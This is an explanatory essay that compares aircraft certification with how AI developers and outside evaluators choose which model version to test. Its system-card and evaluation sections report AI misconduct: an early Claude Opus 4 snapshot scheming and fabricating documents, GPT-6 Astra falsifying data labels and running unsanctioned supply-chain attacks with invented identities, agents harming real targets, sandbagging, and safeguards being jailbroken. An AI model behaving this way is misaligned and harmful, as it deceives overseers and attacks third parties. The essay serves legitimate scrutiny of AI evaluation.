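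Good records don't guarantee that the regulator will accept a test. If EASA had decided to witness a test and the company ran it without EASA there, the company may have to repeat it. EASA may also agree to fly or witness a test before the type design is fully defined, then require a repeat afterwards to make sure the conclusion still holds after any later changes. Even these early tests need a statement of conformity.

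Some tests are impractical to repeat, and the order lists the maximum brake energy test as one of them. In this test, the crew stops an aircraft when the brakes have to absorb as much energy as they are designed to take. Instead of asking for a second test, the FAA may let its staff take part in the company's own. In that case the company has to show before the test that the aircraft conforms, because there may be no later chance to correct a mismatch.

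An applicant can also use data that the FAA approved for somebody else's design, but must show that any differences between the designs don't affect airworthiness or compliance with the rules. If the FAA has seen a modification before, it can excuse a new applicant from repeating a test if it judges that, as with the thick panel, the margins are large enough that the result wouldn't change.

### The refuelling pods that worked

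Boeing's KC-46, a US Air Force aerial refuelling tanker based on the 767 airliner, shows what can happen when a part performs well but its maker can't document it. The FAA had to certify the tanker's design before the Air Force gave its own approval. A pod under each wing trails a hose, so the tanker can refuel two aircraft at once.

*KC-46 Tanker Modernization* (2017), a report by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the delay. The pods had performed well in flight tests before the August 2016 decision to begin low-rate production, and programme officials did not regard their design as a significant risk. But the supplier could not yet give the FAA the documents it needed to determine that the parts matched an approved design. Boeing officials told GAO that Boeing and the supplier had underestimated how much detail the FAA would need in the drawings. The supplier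 had been making this version of the pod since 2000 but had never been through FAA certification. It had spent the previous three years negotiating with its own suppliers for the missing documents.

An earlier GAO report, quoted in AINonline's *Boeing Faces 'Challenging Road' to Delivering KC-46A Tanker* (2016), found that the supplier built the pods and another hose system, mounted on the aircraft's centreline, without following the FAA's processes. The report put the delay to their certification at more than three years.

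Boeing had a contract to deliver 18 tankers and nine sets of pods by August 2017. The revised schedule moved the deadline to October 2018 and let Boeing deliver the aircraft and the pods separately. The pods caused only part of the 14-month delay, since GAO also attributes it to other FAA certifications and to slow flight testing.

In early 2017, officials expected the FAA to approve the design of the KC-46's wing refueling pods that July. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Five Years Later, KC-46 Wing Refueling Pods Still Lack FAA Approval* reported in February 2024 that the pods still lacked approval, although the Air Force said it had tested them successfully in 2019. Paperwork may not explain all of this later delay, since Everstine's *KC-46 RVS, Refueling Pod Fixes Holding Up Test Process* describes Pentagon testers waiting for the pods themselves to be revamped.

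The FAA had reason to require drawings as well as successful flights, because a flight shows only that the pods on that aircraft worked. The pods had been in production for more than 15 years, which is some evidence that the supplier could build them consistently. But if nobody has the drawing for a valve made by a subcontractor, an inspector can't tell whether the pods on the eighteenth tanker contain the same valve or a cheaper one.

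### MCAS: a changed function and an old safety assessment

The supplier of the KC-46 pods lacked documents. Boeing had the documents for a flight-control function on its 737 MAX, but some of the most important ones described an earlier version of the function.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted further forward, and they affected how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could move the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing first intended MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It would act only if the aircraft was both at a high angle to the airflow and under a high g-force, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees at a time.

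During flight testing, Boeing found that the aircraft also needed help at low speed, close to a stall. Control surfaces have less effect at lower speeds, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original figure. It also removed the g-force condition, so a wrong reading from a single sensor could now set off the larger movement.

Boeing concluded internally that the change did not make a malfunction more serious. The safety assessment it had given the FAA still contained the 0.6-degree limit. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found, in a June 2020 timeline of the certification, that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the revised function, while key certification engineers and the staff responsible for pilot training did not. An international panel of aviation authorities had reported in October 2019 that information about MCAS reached the FAA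 in fragments, through groups that had little contact with one another.

The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of them crashed after false sensor readings had repeatedly activated MCAS. The crashes killed 346 people.

A conforming test aircraft could not have prevented this. If the design data called for the revised MCAS and the flight-control computer contained it, the aircraft conformed. The inspector does not compare the aircraft with the safety assessment. As Boeing updated its test aircraft to match the new design, the aircraft moved further from what the assessment described.

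Flight testing was also unlikely to reveal the danger. Test pilots could establish that MCAS improved the handling as intended when its sensors worked. The safety assessment and simulator tests had to address whether pilots could cope when a sensor failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the unwanted stabilizer movement but not the sensor failure that could cause it. The pilots therefore didn't face the alarms that such a failure would also have set off.

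The comparison that EASA prescribes for tests would have helped if Boeing had applied it to the safety analysis. Boeing would have had to check which version of the design each analysis assumed and whether the final design still matched it. European rules from 2019 partly address this by requiring an applicant to update its certification programme when a design change may affect the likelihood or consequences of an overlooked failure to comply. But the applicant must first recognize that the change could have that effect, and Boeing had concluded that the MCAS change did not increase the danger.

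Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires airliner makers to give the FAA the safety assessment, design details, intended functions and failure modes of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. They must also disclose any later discovery or design change that would materially alter what they have submitted. The FAA must set milestones during certification to check whether a system has changed so much that it should count as novel or unusual. The duty to disclose applies even when the FAA has delegated part of its work to the company's own staff.

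Under these rules Boeing would have had to describe MCAS to the FAA from the start, because it moved the stabilizer without a command from the pilots. The duty to report later changes is less certain to work, since it depends on somebody deciding that a change is material, and a company that considers a change harmless may also consider it immaterial. But Boeing would have struggled to defend that judgement if its submission had given a limit of 0.6 degrees for a system that could now move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees.

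## Which version of an AI model do evaluators test?

AI developers don't sign a statement of conformity. The closest equivalent is the system card's description, often a single phrase, of the version the evaluators used. Even a single system card can clearly list the versions used in one evaluation and omit the version used in another.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, first published on 3 September 2026, lists five outside groups that tested the model. One of them, Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, had three days with what OpenAI calls a "near-final, representative version". In a simulated research task, this version falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

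"Representative" implies that none of OpenAI's later changes would affect the result. EASA would expect an aircraft maker to list those changes and justify the claim, but OpenAI does neither. Apollo concluded little from the low rate, because it had little time for testing and the model's reasoning often included remarks that it might be in a test.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested four versions of OpenAI's Astra: a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only checkpoint and two configurations with safeguards. OpenAI mostly makes clear which version produced which result. The pre-release checkpoint scored 57.8 percent on a virology test. The helpful-only checkpoint reached 83 percent of the published performance when rebuilding biological AI models from research papers. One of the safeguarded configurations refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought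 it should refuse. Quoting all three figures as results for "Astra" would wrongly imply that they came from a single system. OpenAI doesn't say how the pre-release checkpoint differed from the model it released.

Gray Swan, a company that checks whether hidden instructions in documents or web pages can hijack a model, tested a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint". Given 15 attempts at each scenario, its attacks had an estimated success rate of 8.5 percent against this checkpoint, compared with 27.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. The checkpoint seems closer to the product, although OpenAI doesn't specify which safeguards were on.

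OpenAI does not identify the checkpoints tested by the other two groups, the security company Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) later reported that AISI had tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

AISI gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to be on by accident. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was out of bounds, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Editing the instructions cut the rate by a factor of 30, so an unrecorded difference in a system prompt could plausibly have as large an effect.

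AISI also couldn't be sure that the service it tested would match the one customers received. On long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80 percent of the model's reasoning summaries were missing. OpenAI reports that AISI warned this could undermine monitoring if it continued after release.

### What developers say about their own tests

OpenAI doesn't identify a checkpoint for its own tests of Astra either. The card is less precise about this than the older o1 card.

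Some results under Astra's name come from a different model. In an appendix, OpenAI compares Astra with the cheaper GPT-6 Sol on four tests related to dangerous biological design. For two of the four, Astra's column gives the score of a helpful-only version, because OpenAI reports whichever result came closest to its danger threshold. On predicting how well bat coronaviruses enter mammalian cells, for example, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary one 0.42. On predicting the effect of changes to a protein, the ordinary version did better, 0.40 to 0.35. Reporting the more worrying result is a cautious way to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and OpenAI discloses the substitution in a note, but the resulting column combines scores from two versions of the model.

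The settings can also vary from one score to the next. Fortune (2026) noted a disclaimer in OpenAI's announcement that each score was the highest at any effort level. The effort level sets how long the model reasons before it answers. A model might do best on one benchmark at high effort and on another at medium effort, but a customer has to choose a level before knowing which will work better. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Fortune that the system card didn't always properly explain how OpenAI had run its evaluations.

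A developer can also get its own test configuration wrong. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, to correct a "misconfiguration" that it didn't describe. The original figures had been public for nearly three weeks.

Anthropic tests several versions too. Its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the helpful-only version fell well short of being able to run an online influence campaign alone, while the fully trained model refused. Safety instructions in the system prompt on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, also improved the handling of harmful requests compared with the programming interface without a system prompt. The chat site's results are therefore not a reliable guide for a business that builds on the interface.

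Separate results for each version of a model are more useful than pooled ones. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes Anthropic's description of a check for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from a mixture that included two partially trained snapshots, the final snapshot and a helpful-only version. A mixed sample is a reasonable way to find out whether sandbagging occurred at any stage, but it is less informative about the released model. For example, if 250 of the transcripts came from the final snapshot and 4 of them showed sandbagging, the rate for the released model would be 1.6 percent. If the other versions showed none, the pooled rate would be 0.4 percent.

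Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. In its summary of outside testing by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, Anthropic describes the results as consistent with its own assessment but doesn't identify the version that METR tested.

Google often lets customers use a preview of a model before the finished version is generally available. Testing a preview has the advantage that customers can use the model the results describe, at least until Google replaces it. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind warned that it might update the card with new evaluations as it revised the model, and promised a fuller technical report after general availability. Readers then have to match each edition of the card to the right version of the model. The index in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives one date for each card. For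 Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on 30 September 2026, the index gives the date of an update, 13 October.

The reader may also need an older model's card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the evaluation approach and the known limitations. Using the same test method for two models is good practice because it makes their scores comparable. Reusing the list of limitations is less sound, since a new model may have lost some of the old ones and gained others.

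### METR's test of an early Mythos

METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added the result to its public chart on 8 May. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for the early version, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

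METR labels the entry "Claude Mythos Preview (early)", which makes clear that it isn't the final model. The label doesn't specify what changed afterwards, and those changes determine whether "at least 16 hours" also holds for the version Anthropic released. Further training usually makes a model more capable, and the lower bound would then still be valid. But a developer may also use the last weeks before release to train a model to refuse more requests or to stop and ask for permission, and either could make it fail tasks that the early version completed.

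The table shows what developers and evaluators state about the versions tested in 2026. "None stated" in the last column means they report no repeat of the test on the released model, though someone may have run one privately.

| Evaluator | Model | Object tested | Stated difference from the release | Retest of the final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra | Near-final version | None; OpenAI calls it representative | None stated |
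| SecureBio | GPT-6 Astra | Pre-release checkpoint, helpful-only checkpoint, two safeguarded configurations | Classifiers off for capability tests; changes to the weights not described | None stated |
| Gray Swan | GPT-6 Astra | Safeguards-enabled checkpoint | None | None stated |
| UK AISI | GPT-6 Astra | Not identified by OpenAI; pre-release, according to The Next Web | Cyber classifiers off | None stated; follow-up experiments under way |
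| Irregular | GPT-6 Astra | Not identified | None | None stated |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | Helpful-only version and fully trained model | Helpful-only version lacks the usual refusals | Influence-campaign test covered the fully trained model |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (sandbagging check) | Two partial snapshots, final snapshot, helpful-only version | Training incomplete in two snapshots | Final snapshot was in the sample |
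| METR | Claude Mythos Preview | Early version, March 2026 | Only the label "early" | None stated |

Evaluators can more easily test the released version of a model when its developer publishes the weights. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. DeepSeek had already released the weights of all three, so anyone could download the same files and check the results.

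### Four earlier disputes

#### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024 together with a system card. Later that month, Zvi Mowshowitz argued in his newsletter post *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that much of the testing described in the card had used an earlier version of the model.

OpenAI's account largely supports his factual claims. According to the card's *Scope of testing* section, the outside red-teaming and the tests for severe risks used a near-final checkpoint, while several other safety tests used the release version. OpenAI reports that the two versions shared a base model and that the later one was better at following instructions and producing the requested format. It called these changes incremental and judged that the earlier results on severe risks still applied.

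OpenAI's explanation may have been right, but better formatting can raise a capability score. A model that can answer 60 percent of a test's questions but loses a tenth of its correct answers to formatting errors would score 54 percent. If further training cut that loss to one in fifty, the score would rise to 58.8 percent, although the model had learned nothing new about the subject. The rise could matter if the first score was close to a danger threshold, but it wouldn't if the score was far below. OpenAI could have made its explanation more convincing by repeating a few of the most sensitive tests on the release version.

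#### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its system card included findings from Apollo Research, which had tested an early snapshot of the model. Apollo found that the snapshot schemed and deceived so often that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. The snapshot had fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself, and tried to write self-spreading malicious code.

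Anthropic didn't dispute that the snapshot behaved badly. It linked the findings to a wider problem with early versions, which were too willing to follow harmful instructions in a system prompt. Anthropic had accidentally left out a set of training examples meant to prevent this. It corrected the omission in later training and said its own tests showed the problem was largely fixed in the released model.

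This is a good example of an early test working as intended, but the evidence for the repair was weaker than the evidence for the fault. Apollo, an outside group, had found the fault. The card contained no second result from Apollo to confirm the repair, so the evidence for the repair came mainly from Anthropic.

Apollo's advice was about a snapshot of Claude Opus 4 that customers never received, but some people took it as a warning against the released model.

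#### OpenAI's o3

In the third dispute, a test result made the product look better than it was. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, and the ARC Prize Foundation published the model's scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. The preview version scored 75.7 percent within the foundation's spending limit and 87.5 percent with about 172 times as much computation.

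OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it again. The released model scored 41 percent at low reasoning effort and 53 percent at medium. OpenAI told ARC Prize that this was a different model from the preview tested in December. OpenAI said it had tuned the released model for chat and product use, and that every version on sale used less computation than the preview.

The December scores were still correct for the preview. They showed what OpenAI could achieve with a great deal of computation, which interested many researchers. But for four months they were also the public's best evidence about a product called o3, and the product turned out to be much weaker on this test. ARC Prize could correct the impression because it had access to the released model and tested it.

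#### Llama 4

Also in April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a rating of 1417, which put it in second place on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta's announcement called the version it had entered an "experimental chat version", and a note said that Meta had optimized it for conversation. Meta released the weights of a different version for download.

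LMArena said Meta should have made the customization clearer, and it changed its own policies. It also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, which showed the experimental version giving long, chatty answers with many emojis. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had privately tried 27 variants on LMArena before the launch. Keeping the best variant inflates the score, much like keeping the one passing run of a repeated test. If all 27 were equally good, and random error in the ratings had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would on average be about 20 points too high. Luck alone probably can't explain the fall from second place to 32nd, so the experimental version does seem to have been better at winning votes.

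Meta disclosed the difference, as OpenAI did for o1. But Meta's disclosure was in a footnote, and most people who repeated "second on LMArena" as a fact about Llama 4 had presumably never seen it.

### Why test a model before it is finished?

Evaluators test early versions mainly because their findings can still change the model. Anthropic could act on the problems Apollo found in an early version of Opus 4 because the model was still in training. If Apollo had first seen the model on the day of its release, customers would have had the faulty version while Anthropic worked on a new one. Testing that late would be worse for a model with public weights, since the developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

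Testing also takes time, and developers rarely give outside evaluators much of it. Apollo had access to Astra for three days and could see the model's reasoning on only two of them. AISI couldn't complete its planned tests of how well monitors would work when Astra acted as an agent. If outside testing could start only when the final checkpoint was ready, the developer would have to delay the launch or give evaluators even less time.

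When a company is deciding whether to use a model internally, the early checkpoint is the right version to test, because a model can do harm before anybody outside the company uses it. OpenAI now requires Astra-class models to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use them widely as coding agents. It introduced stricter controls after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation in July 2026.

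Testing earlier checkpoints can also reveal problems that a test of the final version would miss. OpenAI measured, at several points in training, how often Astra's written reasoning showed it adjusting its behaviour to suit a grader or monitor. It did so because a model may stop writing such thoughts down as training continues, so a test of the final version alone could miss the behaviour. Interim checkpoints also exposed a faulty test. Evaluators were supposed to keep secret how many proteins in each group of five would bind to a target, but some checkpoints worked out that there was only one because a setting in the test software had "single_true" in its name. OpenAI has since decided to retire the test.

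### The case against relying on the result

Critics reply that the published result may describe a model nobody can use. This is a fair complaint when the developer publishes the result under the product's name, though "nobody" is too strong, since a company's own staff may use an early checkpoint for weeks.

Testing a version other than the released one can cause errors in either direction. The early Opus 4 made the product look more dangerous than it probably was, while the o3 preview and the experimental Llama 4 made the products look more capable than they were. An early result can also make a product look safer than it is, if the model gains a dangerous ability in the last stage of training. Readers therefore can't correct for the difference with a simple rule, such as treating every early result as a lower bound.

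The developer also usually controls which version an outside evaluator gets, what changes afterwards, and how much of this it publishes. It has an incentive to repeat tests that gave poor results but not those that gave good ones. There isn't enough public evidence to say how often developers do this, but an outside evaluator who has seen only one checkpoint can't rule it out.

Testing the product after release doesn't fully solve the problem, because outsiders may lose access they need. Apollo wanted to compare how often Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol showed awareness of being tested. OpenAI had already released Sol, but Apollo didn't have access to its reasoning, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 instead.

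Early testing and a later retest are compatible, and the retest can sometimes be small. Suppose that an early checkpoint falsifies data in 36 percent of runs, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Apollo's test, and the developer says it has fixed the problem. If the fix did nothing, the chance of seeing 20 clean runs in a row would be

(1 − 0.36)²⁰ ≈ 0.00013

or about 1 in 7,500. Twenty runs would therefore be enough to show that something had changed. They would say almost nothing about whether a rate of 17 in 10,000 had stayed the same, since 20 clean runs would be the normal result even if the rate had risen tenfold. A developer could at least retest the behaviours that were common in the early version, and for the rare ones it would have to explain why the remaining training shouldn't have affected them.

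OpenAI took this kind of care with the target of one of its Astra tests. Its security experts asked the model to break into a widely used web browser, and it succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they gave Astra the official release and asked it to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours.

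## What does a test without the product's safeguards show?

The browser copy in OpenAI's test was missing some protections by accident. Evaluators often remove a model's own protections on purpose, to find out what the model could do if those protections failed. A customer or regulator may instead want to know what a user can obtain from the product, which can be much less. For example, a model may be able to write a working attack on a browser while a classifier stops almost everybody who asks for one.

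Testing the bare model shows what a user might get if the classifiers and account checks failed but the model's trained refusals still worked. Testing a helpful-only version shows what might happen if the refusals failed too. That scenario is plausible. Anthropic concedes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that a determined state with enough resources could have a significant chance of reaching the unprotected model's biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. But neither test shows what a user of the product gets, because the evaluators have removed the protections that largely determine it.

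### The upper-bound argument

There is one exception. If a model can't do a harmful task even with its protections off, the protected product presumably can't do it either. In November 2024 AISI published a template for such "inability" arguments, for use in showing that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Evaluators try to get the unprotected model to do the task, and it fails.
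2. They tried hard enough for the failure to show that the model is unable to do it.
3. The model in the product is no more capable than the one they tested.
4. Safeguards can block or interrupt the model, but they can't add to its abilities.
5. Therefore no user can get the product to do the task.

Testing a model without the product's safeguards can show that the product is safe without measuring how good the safeguards are, but only if the model fails at the harmful task. If the model succeeds, the product may or may not be safe, depending on its safeguards.

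The weak point is easier to see in symbols. Let U be the best success rate that anyone could get from the unprotected model, and P the best rate that anyone could get from the product. If the product's model is no more capable and safeguards only subtract, then

P ≤ U

But evaluators don't know U. They have a measured rate, M, and since they may have missed the best approach,

M ≤ U

These two facts don't show that P is below M. Suppose the evaluators get 5 percent, the best possible approach would get 40 percent, and a patient user gets 15 percent from the product despite its safeguards. M, the supposed upper bound, is then too low by a factor of three. The argument works only if M is close to U, so it depends heavily on how well the evaluators prompted the model and how much time and computation they gave it.

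On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, AISI found that models kept making progress as it let them process more text, up to the largest amounts it tried. AISI is therefore careful about what it concludes from failures. Early checkpoints of Mythos 5 didn't complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, and AISI drew no strong conclusion about what Mythos 5 could do to such systems.

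Testing a model alone also leaves out the user. A model that can't finish a task by itself may still help a chemist finish it, so Anthropic also ran trials with people. In one, seven chemists with PhDs worked with the model and three had only the internet.

The tested version can also be less capable than the product. A helpful-only model is trained differently, which could reduce its ability, and it often comes from an earlier checkpoint. In OpenAI's protein test of Astra, for instance, the helpful-only version did worse than the ordinary one. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for much of its biological and chemical testing of Mythos 5. It says in a footnote that it didn't directly compare this snapshot with the final model, but expects their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. It also noticed that the helpful-only version sometimes considered refusing or underperforming,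 but judged that this didn't significantly affect its conclusions.

Anthropic may well be right on both points. But a small unmeasured difference matters more close to a threshold, and Anthropic describes its finding that Mythos 5 falls short of its threshold for novel weapons as "much less clear" than for earlier models. This concern is smaller because Anthropic ran its automated tests for novel weapons on the final model. It also used the final model for the exercise that produced the strongest warning sign, in which teams of biologists and AI specialists designed a defence against a crop disease.

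Even if every step holds, the argument covers only what a model can do. A model that can't pick a lock won't pick one in any setting, but its inclination to try can vary with the instructions, the task, and whether it suspects it is being tested. A product differs from an evaluator's simulation in all of these, so a low rate of attempts in the simulation doesn't rule out a high rate in use.

### Astra with its classifiers off

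On 28 September 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, a test of inclination. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they already trust. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the pre-release Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. OpenAI's system card gives a lower rate, about 12 percent, presumably from a different set of runs.

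In AISI's simulation, Astra did this more than four times as often as Sol. AISI thinks the model might also try it outside a simulation, and an earlier accident gives that some support. In one of its cyber tests with real internet access, AISI found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its classifiers disabled, took the other two. OpenAI says the configurations in such incidents "did not reflect ordinary deployment".

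The figure of 29.2 percent is not the rate at which the public version attacks anyone. A rough formula for that rate is

r = a × (1 − b)

where a is how often the model would carry out an attack if nothing stopped it, and b is the share of attacks that the safeguards stop. AISI measured a for a pre-release model in one simulation, and did not measure b. If the classifiers stopped 99 attacks in 100, the rate in the same simulation would fall to about 0.3 percent. The formula also assumes that the model behaves the same when something blocks it, although a blocked agent might give up or look for another route.

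The simulation lacked another protection, a person to answer questions. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission. A customer who was watching could have refused Astra's request.

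Other tests rank the two models the other way round. OpenAI says Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall in its own alignment evaluations. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports a simulation in which Astra received 34 of the more serious flags, in 54,218 tasks, and Sol received 73. So Astra looks several times worse than Sol in AISI's simulation and about twice as good in this one. Both results may be correct, because AISI drew on past incidents to look for a particular kind of failure, while the larger simulation probably covered more ordinary work. Neither rate is a good forecast for a customer whose work is unlike both tests.

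Astra's abilities are easier to judge. In December 2026, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* introduced Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted way in. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards and warns that the results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged". OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's Turkish-language report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI said it had released the model with stricter safeguards and required extra vetting for wider access.

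This result rules out the upper-bound argument for Astra on tasks of this kind. The case for the public version must depend on its safeguards, which Zero Energy did not test.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports AISI's view that the results show the models' minimum capabilities. That is fair for the network as AISI built it, since better software or a human helper might have improved the results. But the network was easier to attack than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a router error that let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation, and no human defenders responded to the attack. The models might do worse on a correctly configured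 network. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

### One set of weights, two products

Anthropic sells the same model with and without some of its safeguards, which makes the comparison easier. In June 2026 it released one set of weights as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 went on general sale with additional safeguards against misuse, mainly in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted partners. It did the same in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those models explains.

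For the partners who use Mythos 5, a test with the safeguards off is close to a test of the product. For everybody else it is a test of something they can't buy. Anthropic chose the version according to the purpose of each test:

| Test in the June 2026 card | Version tested |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical red-teaming, trials with people, automated tests on known biological weapons | Mostly an earlier helpful-only snapshot |
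| Automated tests on novel biological weapons, crop-disease exercise | Final Mythos 5 |
| Anthropic's tests of cyber capability | Mythos 5 with safeguards off |
| AISI's tests of cyber capability | Early checkpoints of Mythos 5 |
| Attempts to defeat the cyber safeguards | Fable 5, or Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards |
| Harmful requests | Mythos 5, and Fable 5 with its classifiers on, with and without a near-final system prompt for claude.ai |

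The results for harmful requests show how little the phrase "with safeguards" can mean. Through the programming interface, with no system prompt, Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 96.94 percent of single harmful requests and Mythos 5 to 97.09 percent, a difference within the margin of error. With the claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5 reached 98.51 percent. The prompt made a much larger difference in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5 responded appropriately in 54 percent of them and Fable 5 in 58 percent, but with the claude.ai prompt Fable 5 did so in 96 percent. The margins of error for these conversations are as large as 14 points either way, but the effect of the prompt is too large to be due to chance.

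Fable 5's extra classifiers detect topics such as cybersecurity and biology, so they weren't designed to help in a conversation about self-harm. The system prompt did help, but it also slightly raised the share of harmless requests that Fable 5 refused, from 0.01 percent to 0.49 percent. Anyone reporting a test of "the safeguarded product" therefore needs to specify which safeguards were on and what they were for.

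The classifiers make much more difference in cybersecurity, but Anthropic infers Fable 5's capability there instead of publishing scores for it. When the classifiers detect a cyber request, Fable 5 usually passes it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the classifiers fired consistently in all its cyber tests, and concludes that Fable 5 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on such tasks. In a test of building attacks on Firefox, Mythos 5 produced a working attack in 88.4 percent of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8 percent, so by Anthropic's inference Fable 5 would succeed about a tenth as often as Mythos 5.

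The inference is reasonable for requests as blatant as those in a benchmark. On ExploitBench, where the task is to attack the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. But this took 27 turns on average, and Anthropic gives no figure for how far the attacks had got by then. A real attacker would also try to avoid notice, unlike someone running a benchmark.

### Testing the safeguards themselves

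In a capability test, evaluators remove the safeguards so that a failure means the model couldn't do the task. In a safeguard test, they choose tasks the model can do, so that a failure means the safeguards worked. Anthropic designed its cyber tasks so that models at the level of the weaker Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete them. It then built an automated attacker that tried to get several models, each with its own safeguards on, to help with these tasks. The attacker succeeded on 73 percent of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57 percent with Opus 4.8 and 5 percent with Fable 5.

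Fable 5's cyber safeguard has two stages. A probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. Running the second model on every message would presumably take much more computing power.

Outsiders did much of their testing on Opus 4.8 fitted with safeguards like Fable 5's, rather than on Fable 5. In a public competition they made about 100,000 attempts and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that defeats the safeguards for most or all tasks, though two methods worked on single tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards weren't identical, because each probe is specific to its model. A private competition on Fable 5 produced no successes, but it had only 2,000 submissions.

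AISI tested the final launch version of the safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers found a way to get answers to single harmful questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get several steps of a longer task, but not reliably all of them, and they were still working on it when Anthropic released the model. Safeguards can evidently fail partially, whereas a test of the model without safeguards shows the worst case, complete failure. An attacker who has got past the safeguards for one question may be able to get much less from the model than that test shows.

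Evaluators often measure safeguards by the effort needed to defeat them. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 announcement by the UK's science and technology department, says that the time AISI's experts took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Every system they tested was still vulnerable in some way. Such times are hard to compare. AISI warned that the hours and days it spent on Fable 5 didn't measure how robust the safeguards were relative to others, because it had needed to adapt its methods to longer tasks.

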